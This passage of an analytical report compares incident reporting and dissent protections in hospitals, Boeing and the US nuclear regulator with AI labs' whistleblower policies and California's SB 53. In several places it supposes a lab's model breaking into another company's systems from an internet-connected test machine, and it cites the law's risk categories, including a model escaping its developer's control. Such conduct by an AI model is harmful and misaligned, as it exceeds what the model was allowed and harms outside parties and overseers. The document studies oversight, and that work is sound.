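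NASA also removed the name of the hospital. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, feedback on a serious report is a bulletin to the whole system that does not name the source, so a nurse who reported a confusing drug cupboard could not count on anyone rearranging it. C3RS, NASA's scheme for the railroads, avoids this problem by returning each report to a team at the railroad concerned. The VA seems to have seen the NASA scheme as a back-up. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems* called it a "safety valve" for events that staff would not report elsewhere, and said that the department's own confidential system had collected 427,900 safety reports.

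England protects investigations rather than routine reports. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, examines selected incidents to find lessons and does not assign blame. The Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids it to disclose what people tell its investigators, a protection known as a "safe space". The investigators can make an exception to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. The safe space does not cover the hospital's own records or conversations between colleagues, such as the one that reached the court in the Bawa-Garba case. The body does not investigate most incidents, so most staff have no access to the protection. In 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the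 Care Quality Commission, which would put investigators who do not assign blame inside the regulator that rates hospitals.

### Reporting under the Danish law

Danish staff filed 5,740 reports in 2004, almost twice the roughly 3,000 that the national board had expected. Lundgaard and colleagues took this as a good sign, but Denmark had no earlier national figure for comparison. The law had also introduced a duty to report, protection from sanctions and a reporting website all at once, and any of these could have produced the reports.

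*Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* (2016) cites an estimate that Danish staff reported only 4% of incidents. The estimate comes from a study of an emergency department, where people may have less time to report than elsewhere, so it may not apply to the whole country. Still, such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of punishment was the main reason Danish staff didn't report incidents.

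*Duke Surgery Patient Safety*, a paper about an anonymous reporting tool for surgery, argued that compulsory hospital reporting systems that require names lead to "grave underreporting" because they let people blame individuals. Denmark made reporting compulsory but let staff leave out their names, and most chose to give them. Lundgaard and colleagues saw this as evidence of trust. It suggests that many people will sign a report if they are protected from sanctions, but those who trusted the system least may not have reported at all.

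Neither case is a fair test of anonymity. The Duke paper mentions that reports rose significantly at one institution in the first year of a web-based system, so a more convenient form may also matter. A fair test would give similar hospital units the same form and the same legal protection, and ask for names in only half of them.

Hospitals can learn something useful from even a small share of incidents. Copenhagen's hospitals received 12 reports of operations planned or begun on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, five of them caught before the first cut. They then introduced a checking procedure in all their surgical departments. After 56 reports about infusion pumps and a detailed investigation, they redistributed the pumps so each department had only one type. These changes are sensible, but nobody seems to have shown that the law made patients safer overall. In *Patient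 safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people, and found no evidence of an improvement despite the system's considerable cost.

In 2024, the Danish government proposed ending the duty to report and closing the national database as part of a plan to cut bureaucracy. Euractiv's *Copenhagen's plan to end patient safety incident reporting system condemned as backward* (2024) reported objections from organisations representing patients, doctors and nurses. The nurses' representative praised the system for letting employees report errors safely. Professional bodies do not often defend a paperwork requirement on their own members, so their objections are some evidence that staff valued the protection, whatever its effect on the share of incidents reported.

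### Comparing reports with medical records

A hospital reporting system's capture rate is the share of harm events that it picks up. The best estimates of this rate come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who has twice compared hospitals' own systems with patients' medical records. The first comparison, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders picked out the records with signs of possible harm, and doctors then read those records to decide what had happened. The inspector general then described each harm event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its reporting system had picked it up.

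The inspector general repeated the study for patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives more of the figures from this repeat study.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
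| Harm events found in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals gave answers about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

In the first study, hospitals had captured only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The second study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than milder ones.

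The improvement may not be due to the 2005 act. The government published its detailed rules for patient safety organisations in November 2008, a month after the first group of patients went home, so the two studies come close to a before-and-after comparison. But there was no comparison group of hospitals outside the act, and the second study counted events that hospitals had captured in any surveillance system. Of the 94 captured events, 54% turned up in a review of medical records and 40% in real-time monitoring of patients. Much of the gain may have come from hospitals searching their own data, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, which is a real improvement but does not mean that staff became more willing to speak up.

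The low capture rates also make staff look more secretive than they were. The doctors counted any harm from medical care, including side effects that nobody could have prevented. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample. A nurse who did not report an expected reaction to a drug was not covering up a mistake. Hospitals were also answering questions about events several years old and may have lost or withheld some of the reports. However, medical records often contain no trace of a close call, such as a wrong dose that a colleague noticed in time, so these studies provide no capture rate for close calls, the easiest events to keep quiet about.

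### Why staff left events unreported

Hospital administrators told the inspector general that staff had probably not seen 62% of the 2008 events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate from 14% to only 38%. On these figures, even the strongest protection from punishment would have left most of the harm unrecorded.

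But the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and a nurse who was afraid of management probably would not have told them. Nurses asked about their own reasons have emphasized fear more. *Analysis of Patient Safety Incident reporting system* surveyed critical-care nurses in South Africa, 35 of whom said they had never used their unit's system. Seventeen gave fear as the reason, ten said that nobody reacted to reports, and eight said they were too busy. These numbers are small, but they resemble the answers of the Chinese nurses who had not reported their own injuries. Unclear rules can also hide fear, because a frightened person can easily decide that an event doesn't need to be reported.

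The rules were unclear. Administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured an event said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none had a list of what to report. Staff tended to think reports were for errors, so they did not file one when a patient suffered a known complication. Ten years later the problem was much the same. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 20% they could not tell the event from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. In the 2008 sample, staff had reported every patient fall, a type of event that hospitals often focus on, but only one of 17 events connected with catheters. A lab that asks engineers to report "anything unsafe" may get similarly uneven reporting. An instruction to report any test machine that can reach the internet would be much harder to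 misunderstand.

Administrators also suspected that staff were short of time or assumed that a colleague would file the report. Legal protection does nothing about either.

Danish law strongly protected staff who reported incidents, but some still thought reporting was futile. In a 2006 evaluation, 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said they did not report incidents because they doubted that the system could prevent future ones. A later survey of 185 patient safety representatives in one Danish region, described in *Learning and feedback*, suggests why. Most representatives talked to reporters from their own unit, but they talked to those from elsewhere much less often. Among representatives whose departments evaluated their changes, only about half usually checked whether the changes had worked. 45% said that personal factors were often or always the cause of an error, while 3% said the same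 of workplace design. A nurse who reports a mistake in such a hospital is safe from discipline but may still be told that she was the cause.

Doctors report less than nurses do. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the first American study, and various other staff filed the rest. Nurses spend more time at the bedside and discovered many of these events while observing patients, so some of the gap exists because they had more chances to notice problems. Lack of faith in the system does not seem to explain the gap, at least in Denmark, where doctors were slightly less likely than nurses to give that as a reason for not reporting. Many American doctors also treat patients in hospitals that do not employ them, so a ban on punishment by the employer may mean little to them. An AI lab would have to check whether its senior researchers were also leaving the reporting to others.

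### Secrecy and the patient's right to know

The drawback of privilege is that a hospital can study how it harmed a patient, write down the causes and keep the document from the patient's family. Hospitals in the 2018 sample had told patients about only around a third of the harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, and they had reported five. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not count any reports to patient safety organisations, because the 2005 act protects that information to encourage reporting.

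Defenders of privilege reply that patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had, because without privilege a careful lawyer would advise the hospital not to write the analysis at all. HHS argues that confidentiality allows hospitals and their staff to report and examine events "without fear of increased liability risk". Patients can still get their medical records and sue, and the act leaves other reporting requirements in place.

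This is a good answer where the record already shows what went wrong. It is weaker when only a nurse knows the important fact, such as that staff had switched off an alarm because it kept sounding for no reason. Defenders of the privilege have to assume that the nurse would have stayed silent without it, and there is little evidence that legal protection changes what people say. A patient who does not know that anything went wrong also has no reason to ask for the record.

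Requiring hospitals to be honest with patients conflicts less with protecting staff who report incidents if the law treats what happened differently from why it happened. After an inquiry into an English hospital scandal, Robert Francis proposed making it a crime to mislead patients about safety incidents. The Health Foundation contrasted this with Denmark's emphasis on protecting people who report. But the law could require a hospital to tell a patient that she received the wrong drug while keeping the nurse's account of the mistake out of disciplinary proceedings. Similarly, a lab whose model had broken into another company's systems could tell that company exactly what the model did while keeping an engineer's admission of ignoring a warning out of their performance review.

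## Pay and dissent at Boeing and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

When a nurse reports giving the wrong drug, she and her manager will usually agree that something went wrong. But an expert who thinks a decision is unsafe often has to convince the manager who made it. Much of what safety staff in an AI lab report is a judgment like the expert's, for example that a test was too weak to support its conclusion or that a model is not ready for release. The aircraft manufacturer Boeing and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, both depend on experts to raise such objections and have tried to protect those who do.

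### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of more than 1,000 people approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft on the FAA's behalf. While doing this work, unit members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays them, so an engineer may have to reject a design that their employer badly wants approved.

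After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review, published in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Over about a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. The panel did not count how many ODA unit members had suffered retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Its findings are therefore better evidence of where managers could retaliate than of how often they did.

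Boeing had already opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. It had separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and given unit members an ombudsperson in 2022. The panel thought the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking helps decide whom a company sends home first when work is short.

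Some unit members said their leaders treated them differently after they raised concerns, or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. Some employees told the panel they had not received a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Each of these events could have had an innocent cause, which makes this sort of retaliation hard to prove.

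The separation was also incomplete in practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Boeing had to audit each engineer's work for the FAA every year, and the engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over their pay and career, took part in the audit. An engineer who had held up a project could therefore get a poor audit from a manager who wanted it finished.

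### Why Boeing employees went to their managers

Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees did not understand which one to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up, one of these systems, was anonymous, and those who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. Some employees hesitated to report because the managers who controlled their pay and promotions might also have to investigate their reports.

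Yet the panel found that employees preferred to take safety problems to their managers. This complicates the case for separation, because those managers also evaluate them. Perhaps most employees trusted their own manager, or found a conversation easier than a form. But the alternatives were confusing systems that employees distrusted, so their preference is weak evidence of how they would use a good one. Relying on managers also left Boeing poorly informed, because these reports did not consistently reach its safety management system, and the panel could not verify that anyone had resolved them systematically.

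The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust, and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider taking company supervisors out of the annual audits. In a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, and said it was tracking their completion. Boeing could complete all 44 without anyone knowing whether unit members felt freer to refuse an approval. When the panel asked Boeing for measures of how well the earlier reforms had worked, the company did not provide any.

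### How NRC staff can object

NRC staff have two formal ways to disagree with the agency. The first, non-concurrence, began in 2006 and is open only to employees with an official role in writing or reviewing a draft document. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes the steps. The employee explains the objection on a form and gives it to their supervisor, who adds comments. The manager responsible for the document then writes down what the agency has done about the objection. The person due to sign the document then signs it or sends it back for more work, so the people producing the document also judge the objection.

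The Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme covers positions the agency has already adopted. Any employee or contractor can file a DPO. A panel reviews it, and the head of the filer's office or region considers it. The programme's directive, NRC (1999), revised in 2004, promised an "independent, impartial review by knowledgeable personnel". The DPO process puts more distance between the reviewers and the disputed decision than non-concurrence does.

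The rules for both processes forbid reprisal, and managers may not count the use of either one against an employee in an appraisal, which is separation of use. According to an internal study of reprisal in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), it was unclear how offices made sure that managers complied. The rules also gave nobody the authority to investigate a claim of reprisal. An employee could file a grievance, but the accused managers might help handle it. The inspector general could also refer a complaint back to those managers.

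### What happened to people who objected

Some people who had filed non-concurrences told the inspector general that their performance ratings had dropped as a result. The auditors interviewed 17 filers and compared the available appraisals from before and after each objection. Three people received a lower rating in the period immediately afterwards. Nothing in the appraisals connected the lower ratings with the objections, but a manager who was punishing dissent would be unlikely to write that down. The auditors also didn't compare the filers with staff who had filed nothing, so the audit cannot show whether three lower ratings were more than would be expected by chance.

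A 2013 survey of filers had worse results. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% reported poor appraisals after objecting, 63% felt left out of work activities and 25% thought they had missed promotions because they had objected. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The first three percentages match six, five and two people out of eight, but 32% does not match any number out of eight, so the figures may describe groups of different sizes.

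Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post by an admirer of the process, pointed out that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are the most likely to answer. Someone who has lost an argument may also see every later slight as punishment. Even so, the blogger would not have been surprised if managers, consciously or not, became more critical of objectors in appraisals.

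People who had filed DPOs were much happier. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had won an award for speaking up. People who had left the agency, perhaps because of how it treated them, were not in the survey.

The contrast between the two groups fits the idea that objectors fare better when someone outside the dispute reviews the objection. But the samples are tiny, and people willing to challenge a settled position may already have been unusually secure.

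Later figures for DPO filers are even harder to interpret. The NRC blacked them out before releasing its study of reprisal, but Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published a leaked copy of the page. Every figure from the 2016 survey was either 0% or 100%, so only one person may have replied. Utility Dive reported that all the 2016 responses described exclusion from work and missed advancement, but "all" may mean one employee. However, Lochbaum, who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, said that more than one filer had told him privately of reporting harm in the survey.

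The NRC's surveys of its whole staff are larger, though few respondents have ever filed an objection. In 2015, 70% of staff responded, down from 87% in 2009. About 15% said they would be unwilling to use the two processes, and 82% of those feared negative consequences. One in five had heard in the past year of someone getting a negative reaction for raising a differing view. But the share who thought it was mostly safe to speak up had risen to 77%, from 45% in 1998.

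When 20% or more of the workers at a nuclear plant fear retaliation, the NRC has usually treated this as something the plant's managers may need to address. Its study estimated that about 20% of the NRC's own employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. Formal complaints barely reflected this fear, as there were apparently only five reports of reprisal in three years.

### Arguments that identify their author

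The NRC said it blacked out the survey results to protect respondents, because few people had filed objections and their names might already be public as a result. Lochbaum called this reasoning "bogus" because percentages contain no names. But if only one person replied, the percentages would show that person's answers, and colleagues might guess who it was.

A technical objection is harder to make anonymous than a survey answer. When Carlson, Shea and Costa objected to issuing an NRC assessment without some clarifying statements, the form gave their names, job titles and reasons. Removing the names would have done little to hide who they were, because only people with an official role in the document could have filed the form, and a manager who had discussed the draft with them would probably have recognised the argument. At Boeing, a unit member who refuses an approval does so openly as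 part of the job. An AI lab might have only two or three people who could explain why a particular test underestimates a model's hacking ability.

Keeping a dissenter's identity from evaluators therefore does little to protect this kind of dissent, and who controls the expert's pay, appraisals and assignments matters more. A promise to disregard dissent is also harder to keep than a promise of immunity for a slip. A railroad manager can ignore one damaged switch when judging a driver, but raising objections is a large part of a safety expert's work, and the employer has a legitimate interest in whether those objections are sound. Someone has to judge them, and it is safer if that person has no stake in the decision the expert opposed.

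The NRC's study suggested a panel that would check personnel actions for signs of retaliation before they took effect. The owners of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants had created a similar board in 2004 to review discipline, promotions and transfers. Several members of the study group thought the NRC did not need one. Such a panel could stop a suspicious demotion but would struggle to notice a raise that was slightly too small.

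In June 2018 the NRC's executive director asked staff to plan a neutral fact-finding process for claims of retaliation. The process would take the investigation away from the accused managers, but only after an employee had been harmed and was willing to complain. The agency also revised its directive on differing professional opinions (DPOs), partly in response to the study. The problem persisted in 2025, when one of the four sessions at a workshop behind the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) covered improving the dissent processes and dealings with the agency's lawyers.

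### What safety experts lose by standing apart

Moving safety experts out of the line of management can reduce their influence and their knowledge of the work. At Boeing, unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and some people saw heated technical argument as interference. The panel worried that in some parts of the company, engineers could not talk openly with unit members during design. An expert who first learns of a flaw when the design is finished has fewer ways to help fix it. Some unit members outside Washington State also felt isolated, but probably more because they were far from Boeing's main sites than because they were independent.

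Independence did not guarantee influence either. FAA employees described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers agreed to overrule unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. If this happens often enough, experts may stop objecting even when their pay is completely safe.

Experts in senior positions may find it easier to object. An NRC spokesman defended non-concurrence by pointing to the head of the agency's risk analysis division, who had objected to a staff paper and kept his job. Of the 17 filers the inspector general interviewed, 11 were in the top ordinary pay grade or above. Senior people may have had more chances to file, since they are more likely to review important documents, but they also have less to fear from one bad appraisal.

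These are good reasons to keep safety experts close to the work, but the manager of that work doesn't have to set their pay. The Boeing panel recommended making clear that unit members could keep their independence while mentoring other engineers and helping them show that a design met the rules. A lab could keep safety researchers in a model team's meetings while someone outside the team decided the researchers' raises. That person would need to know how good the researchers' work was, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask the team's manager. Other safety specialists could judge the work instead, but in a small field they may well be the researchers' friends or rivals.

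## What AI labs' reporting policies and the law provide

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two major AI labs to publish rules for staff who want to report a safety problem. Both promise not to retaliate and accept anonymous reports. But an employee at either company who asks for help may end up talking to someone who influences their pay. Laws in California and the European Union also forbid retaliation, but mostly let labs decide who handles the reports.

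### OpenAI's preference for ordinary conversation

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained a few months earlier that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop them. It revised the policy in January 2026, and that version was still on its website in July.

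OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently in its revised policy. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could cause harm, such as a gap in the testing before a launch.

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in the ordinary course of work, because judging these concerns is "a high context endeavor". This is a good reason, since someone who hears that a test was too weak needs to know what the test was meant to show and how the model was set up, and the people who know that are usually on the same team. The emergency medicine residents who wanted coaches from their own department made much the same argument. At Boeing, though, problems that employees took to their managers did not consistently reach the company's safety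 system. OpenAI tells managers to escalate issues promptly but has not published figures on whether they do.

Staff who are uncomfortable with the normal route can go to Compliance, which oversees the review of reported concerns, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask the reporter questions without learning who they are. This partly answers CIRAS's objection to anonymous reports, if the reporter logs in again to reply.

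Compliance then reviews a safety concern with relevant experts and can send it up to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation, which makes sense for a disagreement that may not involve a broken rule. But Compliance checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, while an engineer usually wants to know whether the decision is safe. An engineer could be right that a test is weak and still be told that the right people had considered it. In a small field, the experts Compliance consults could also have designed the test.

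OpenAI investigates misconduct reports. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and then reports to "the appropriate manager", presumably the accused person's, to agree on the outcome and any discipline. If an engineer has reported a teammate, the same manager may write both of their performance reviews. OpenAI shares a reporter's name only with people who need to know it, which might include that manager.

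An engineer who reported having ignored a warning about a test machine's internet connection would be raising a safety concern and perhaps also confessing to misconduct. OpenAI promises not to punish people for raising concerns, but it does not promise leniency for the mistake itself.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI labs, notes that other misconduct falls under separate Anthropic policies that were not public. AIWI says staff can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP.

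Anthropic's reporting policy, updated in February 2026, lets employees discuss a concern informally without starting an investigation. This is the closest either policy comes to offering help without judgment. Anthropic also requires managers to escalate suspected breaches immediately. That rule should stop reports from getting stuck with a manager, as they sometimes did at Boeing, but it makes managers a poor choice for a confidential conversation. An engineer who isn't yet sure that anyone broke a rule may prefer to ask someone else or not ask at all.

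The Responsible Scaling Officer is the default investigator. There is a practical case for this, since the officer has to interpret the RSP anyway and is well placed to tell whether someone has broken it. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer also approves decisions to develop and release models. An engineer who thinks the officer approved a release based on a faulty test would, by default, be asking the officer to investigate that approval. The NRC's non-concurrence process has a similar weakness.

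Anthropic therefore lets staff choose another senior leader to receive their reports. The July 2026 version of the RSP requires at least one recipient to be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. According to AIWI, such reports previously went to Anthropic's president. The change lets staff report concerns without going through the officer, though the other executive could still run the reporter's own department.

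Under the RSP, Anthropic also shares the full text of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. This could make some reporters harder to identify, because any of those employees could have written an anonymous objection. Before July, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, so probably fewer employees can now spot a misleading omission.

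This is how the two companies' arrangements compare with the four kinds of separation:

| Separation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous line with two-way messages | Anonymous hotline on an outside company's software |
| Use | Ban on retaliation, which does not include "performance management" | Ban on retaliation, which includes false accusations of poor performance |
| Person | Compliance handles escalated safety concerns, but managers and HR remain part of the system | Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior leader; managers must pass reports on |
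| Organisation | Staff inside OpenAI handle internal reports | The outside company passes reports to Anthropic executives |

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum might suit an engineer who has noticed a faulty script that several teams use, but it would be less suitable for someone who wrote the script and ignored a warning about it.

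### When a bad review counts as retaliation

OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some exception like this, or an employee could avoid a poor rating by filing a report. But it is hard to decide which poor ratings are honest. The NRC's auditors, for example, could not tell whether managers had punished the three employees whose ratings fell after they objected.

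OpenAI's other statements show that it does not mean to exempt every appraisal. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that demotions, negative reviews and pay cuts can all be retaliation and that its policy covers them. A bad review therefore counts as retaliation if the manager gave it because the employee reported a concern. The employee would have to show that this was the reason, usually without knowing what the manager was thinking.

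Anthropic lists false accusations of poor performance, the method a resentful manager is most likely to use, as a form of retaliation. But the employee may still have to show that the accusation is false. A manager who has seen an engineer's worst mistakes, or found the engineer tiresome in meetings, may sincerely believe that the engineer's work has declined.

OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to see whether anyone has retaliated. It mentions these checks for complaints such as harassment and discrimination, but does not name AI safety concerns. The check also comes too early to catch much of the harm that can come through an appraisal. If an investigation closes in March and the annual review is in December, the check will come months before the manager writes the review.

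AIWI had commented on OpenAI's 2024 policy, and it assessed the new one in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, HR and senior executives. OpenAI did not describe any way to appeal, and it promised to seek consent before revealing a reporter's identity only in the rules for the EU. AIWI reviewed only the document and acknowledged that OpenAI might do more in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report may not know any more about OpenAI's practice than AIWI did.

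### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies when the Future of Life Institute checked in November 2025, and AIWI reported the same in January 2026. All three had promised staff some protection. Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation. Meta's also promises no retaliation and refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot find. xAI has said that its employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. When Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish their policies, neither replied.

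Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all filled in the institute's questionnaire and chose the answer that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. That independence would be valuable, but the companies chose from three ready-made answers, and this was the most flattering. Outsiders cannot check Google DeepMind's or xAI's answers against those two companies' policies.

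The companies differed more on other questions. xAI's policy covers only violations of the law, so an xAI engineer who thinks a legal safety test is too weak seems to have no protected way to say so. Staff can report violations to the legal department, HR, their manager or a government authority, but managers and HR normally have a part in evaluating employees. xAI also named no specific form of retaliation that the policy prohibits.

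Google DeepMind said the people who handle its reports include AI experts. This weakens OpenAI's argument for raising concerns with the team first, because an expert elsewhere in the company may understand a technical concern once someone explains the background. Google DeepMind also reported that it aims to reach a final outcome within 90 days and that its policy prohibits retaliation through negative performance reviews, pay cuts or exclusion from meetings. As written, this is stronger protection than OpenAI's. But Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many of these experts it has, or whether they work closely with the teams whose decisions they would examine.

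Labs also need someone to act on a report after it is received. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk. It scored 75% on that criterion, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a lab with good but undocumented arrangements would score badly. They still suggest that many labs have not decided who outside the product teams would act on a serious warning.

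### What staff know and expect

A good policy does little for people who don't know about it. In *AI Companies*, an open call for labs to publish their policies, AIWI reports that a "large share" of the current and former employees and contractors it interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so the "large share" could be only a few people. AIWI also campaigns for whistleblowers, so people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it.

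The individual comments are still useful because they describe fears that a policy would have to overcome. One person was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using an official channel. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, the managers who evaluate employees could guess who might be considering a report before anyone had made one. The company could fix this by requiring everyone to take the training.

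AIWI and Coventry University have since designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to recruit through verified entry points and to screen out impostors by asking about details only lab staff would know. No results appear to be public yet, and there seems to be no other survey of lab staff on this subject with a stated sample size.

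The survey's design shows how hard it is to study people who are afraid of being identified. Respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but may prevent any comparison between labs. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but says it will monitor metadata about how people complete the survey to catch fake responses. It may mean different kinds of data, but a suspicious engineer could easily stop filling in the survey at that point. Many of the Chinese nurses similarly doubted that their questionnaire was anonymous.

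Companies can make such research harder. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company, which he did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

The labs could provide better evidence. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and what share of reporters later leave. None of the six labs it rated had done so. The number of reports would be hard to interpret, for the reasons Site 4's experience on the railroads showed. It would be more informative to compare reporters' performance ratings, raises and departures with those of similar colleagues, but a lab would have to do this without revealing who the reporters were.

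For now, some staff can get help outside the lab. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. These experts have no say in the insider's pay. They also cannot see the test results or change the release date, so they are more useful for deciding whether a worry is reasonable than for fixing the problem.

### California's law

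In September 2025, California became the first US state to enact whistleblower protections specifically for AI, through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's protections depend on a person's job and what they report.

Any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53. Because SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee can report a lab for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about it. A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The group could include most people who work on safety or security, or only a few specialists,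 and a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

A danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

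The engineer whose test machine was connected to the internet might not meet this standard. A model getting into one company's systems would be alarming, but it would be hard to argue that this threatened 50 lives. The engineer would have a better case if the lab had promised in its published framework to keep such tests isolated, since breaking that promise could violate SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are protected only if a problem has already injured someone or threatens catastrophic harm. That description omits their right to report violations of the law, but many real safety concerns would involve neither such harm nor a violation.

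SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Large developers are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must update the reporter every month and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses every quarter. These updates address the worry that reporting is futile and make it harder for a middle manager to bury a report. OpenAI's policy promises an update within 30 days for misconduct reports, but AIWI found no commitment in it to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors.

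Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or violation to be protected from retaliation. If a junior researcher honestly reports a fear that turns out to have little basis, and the lab discovers who wrote the report, the researcher might have no claim under the law if a bad review follows, even though they used the channel properly.

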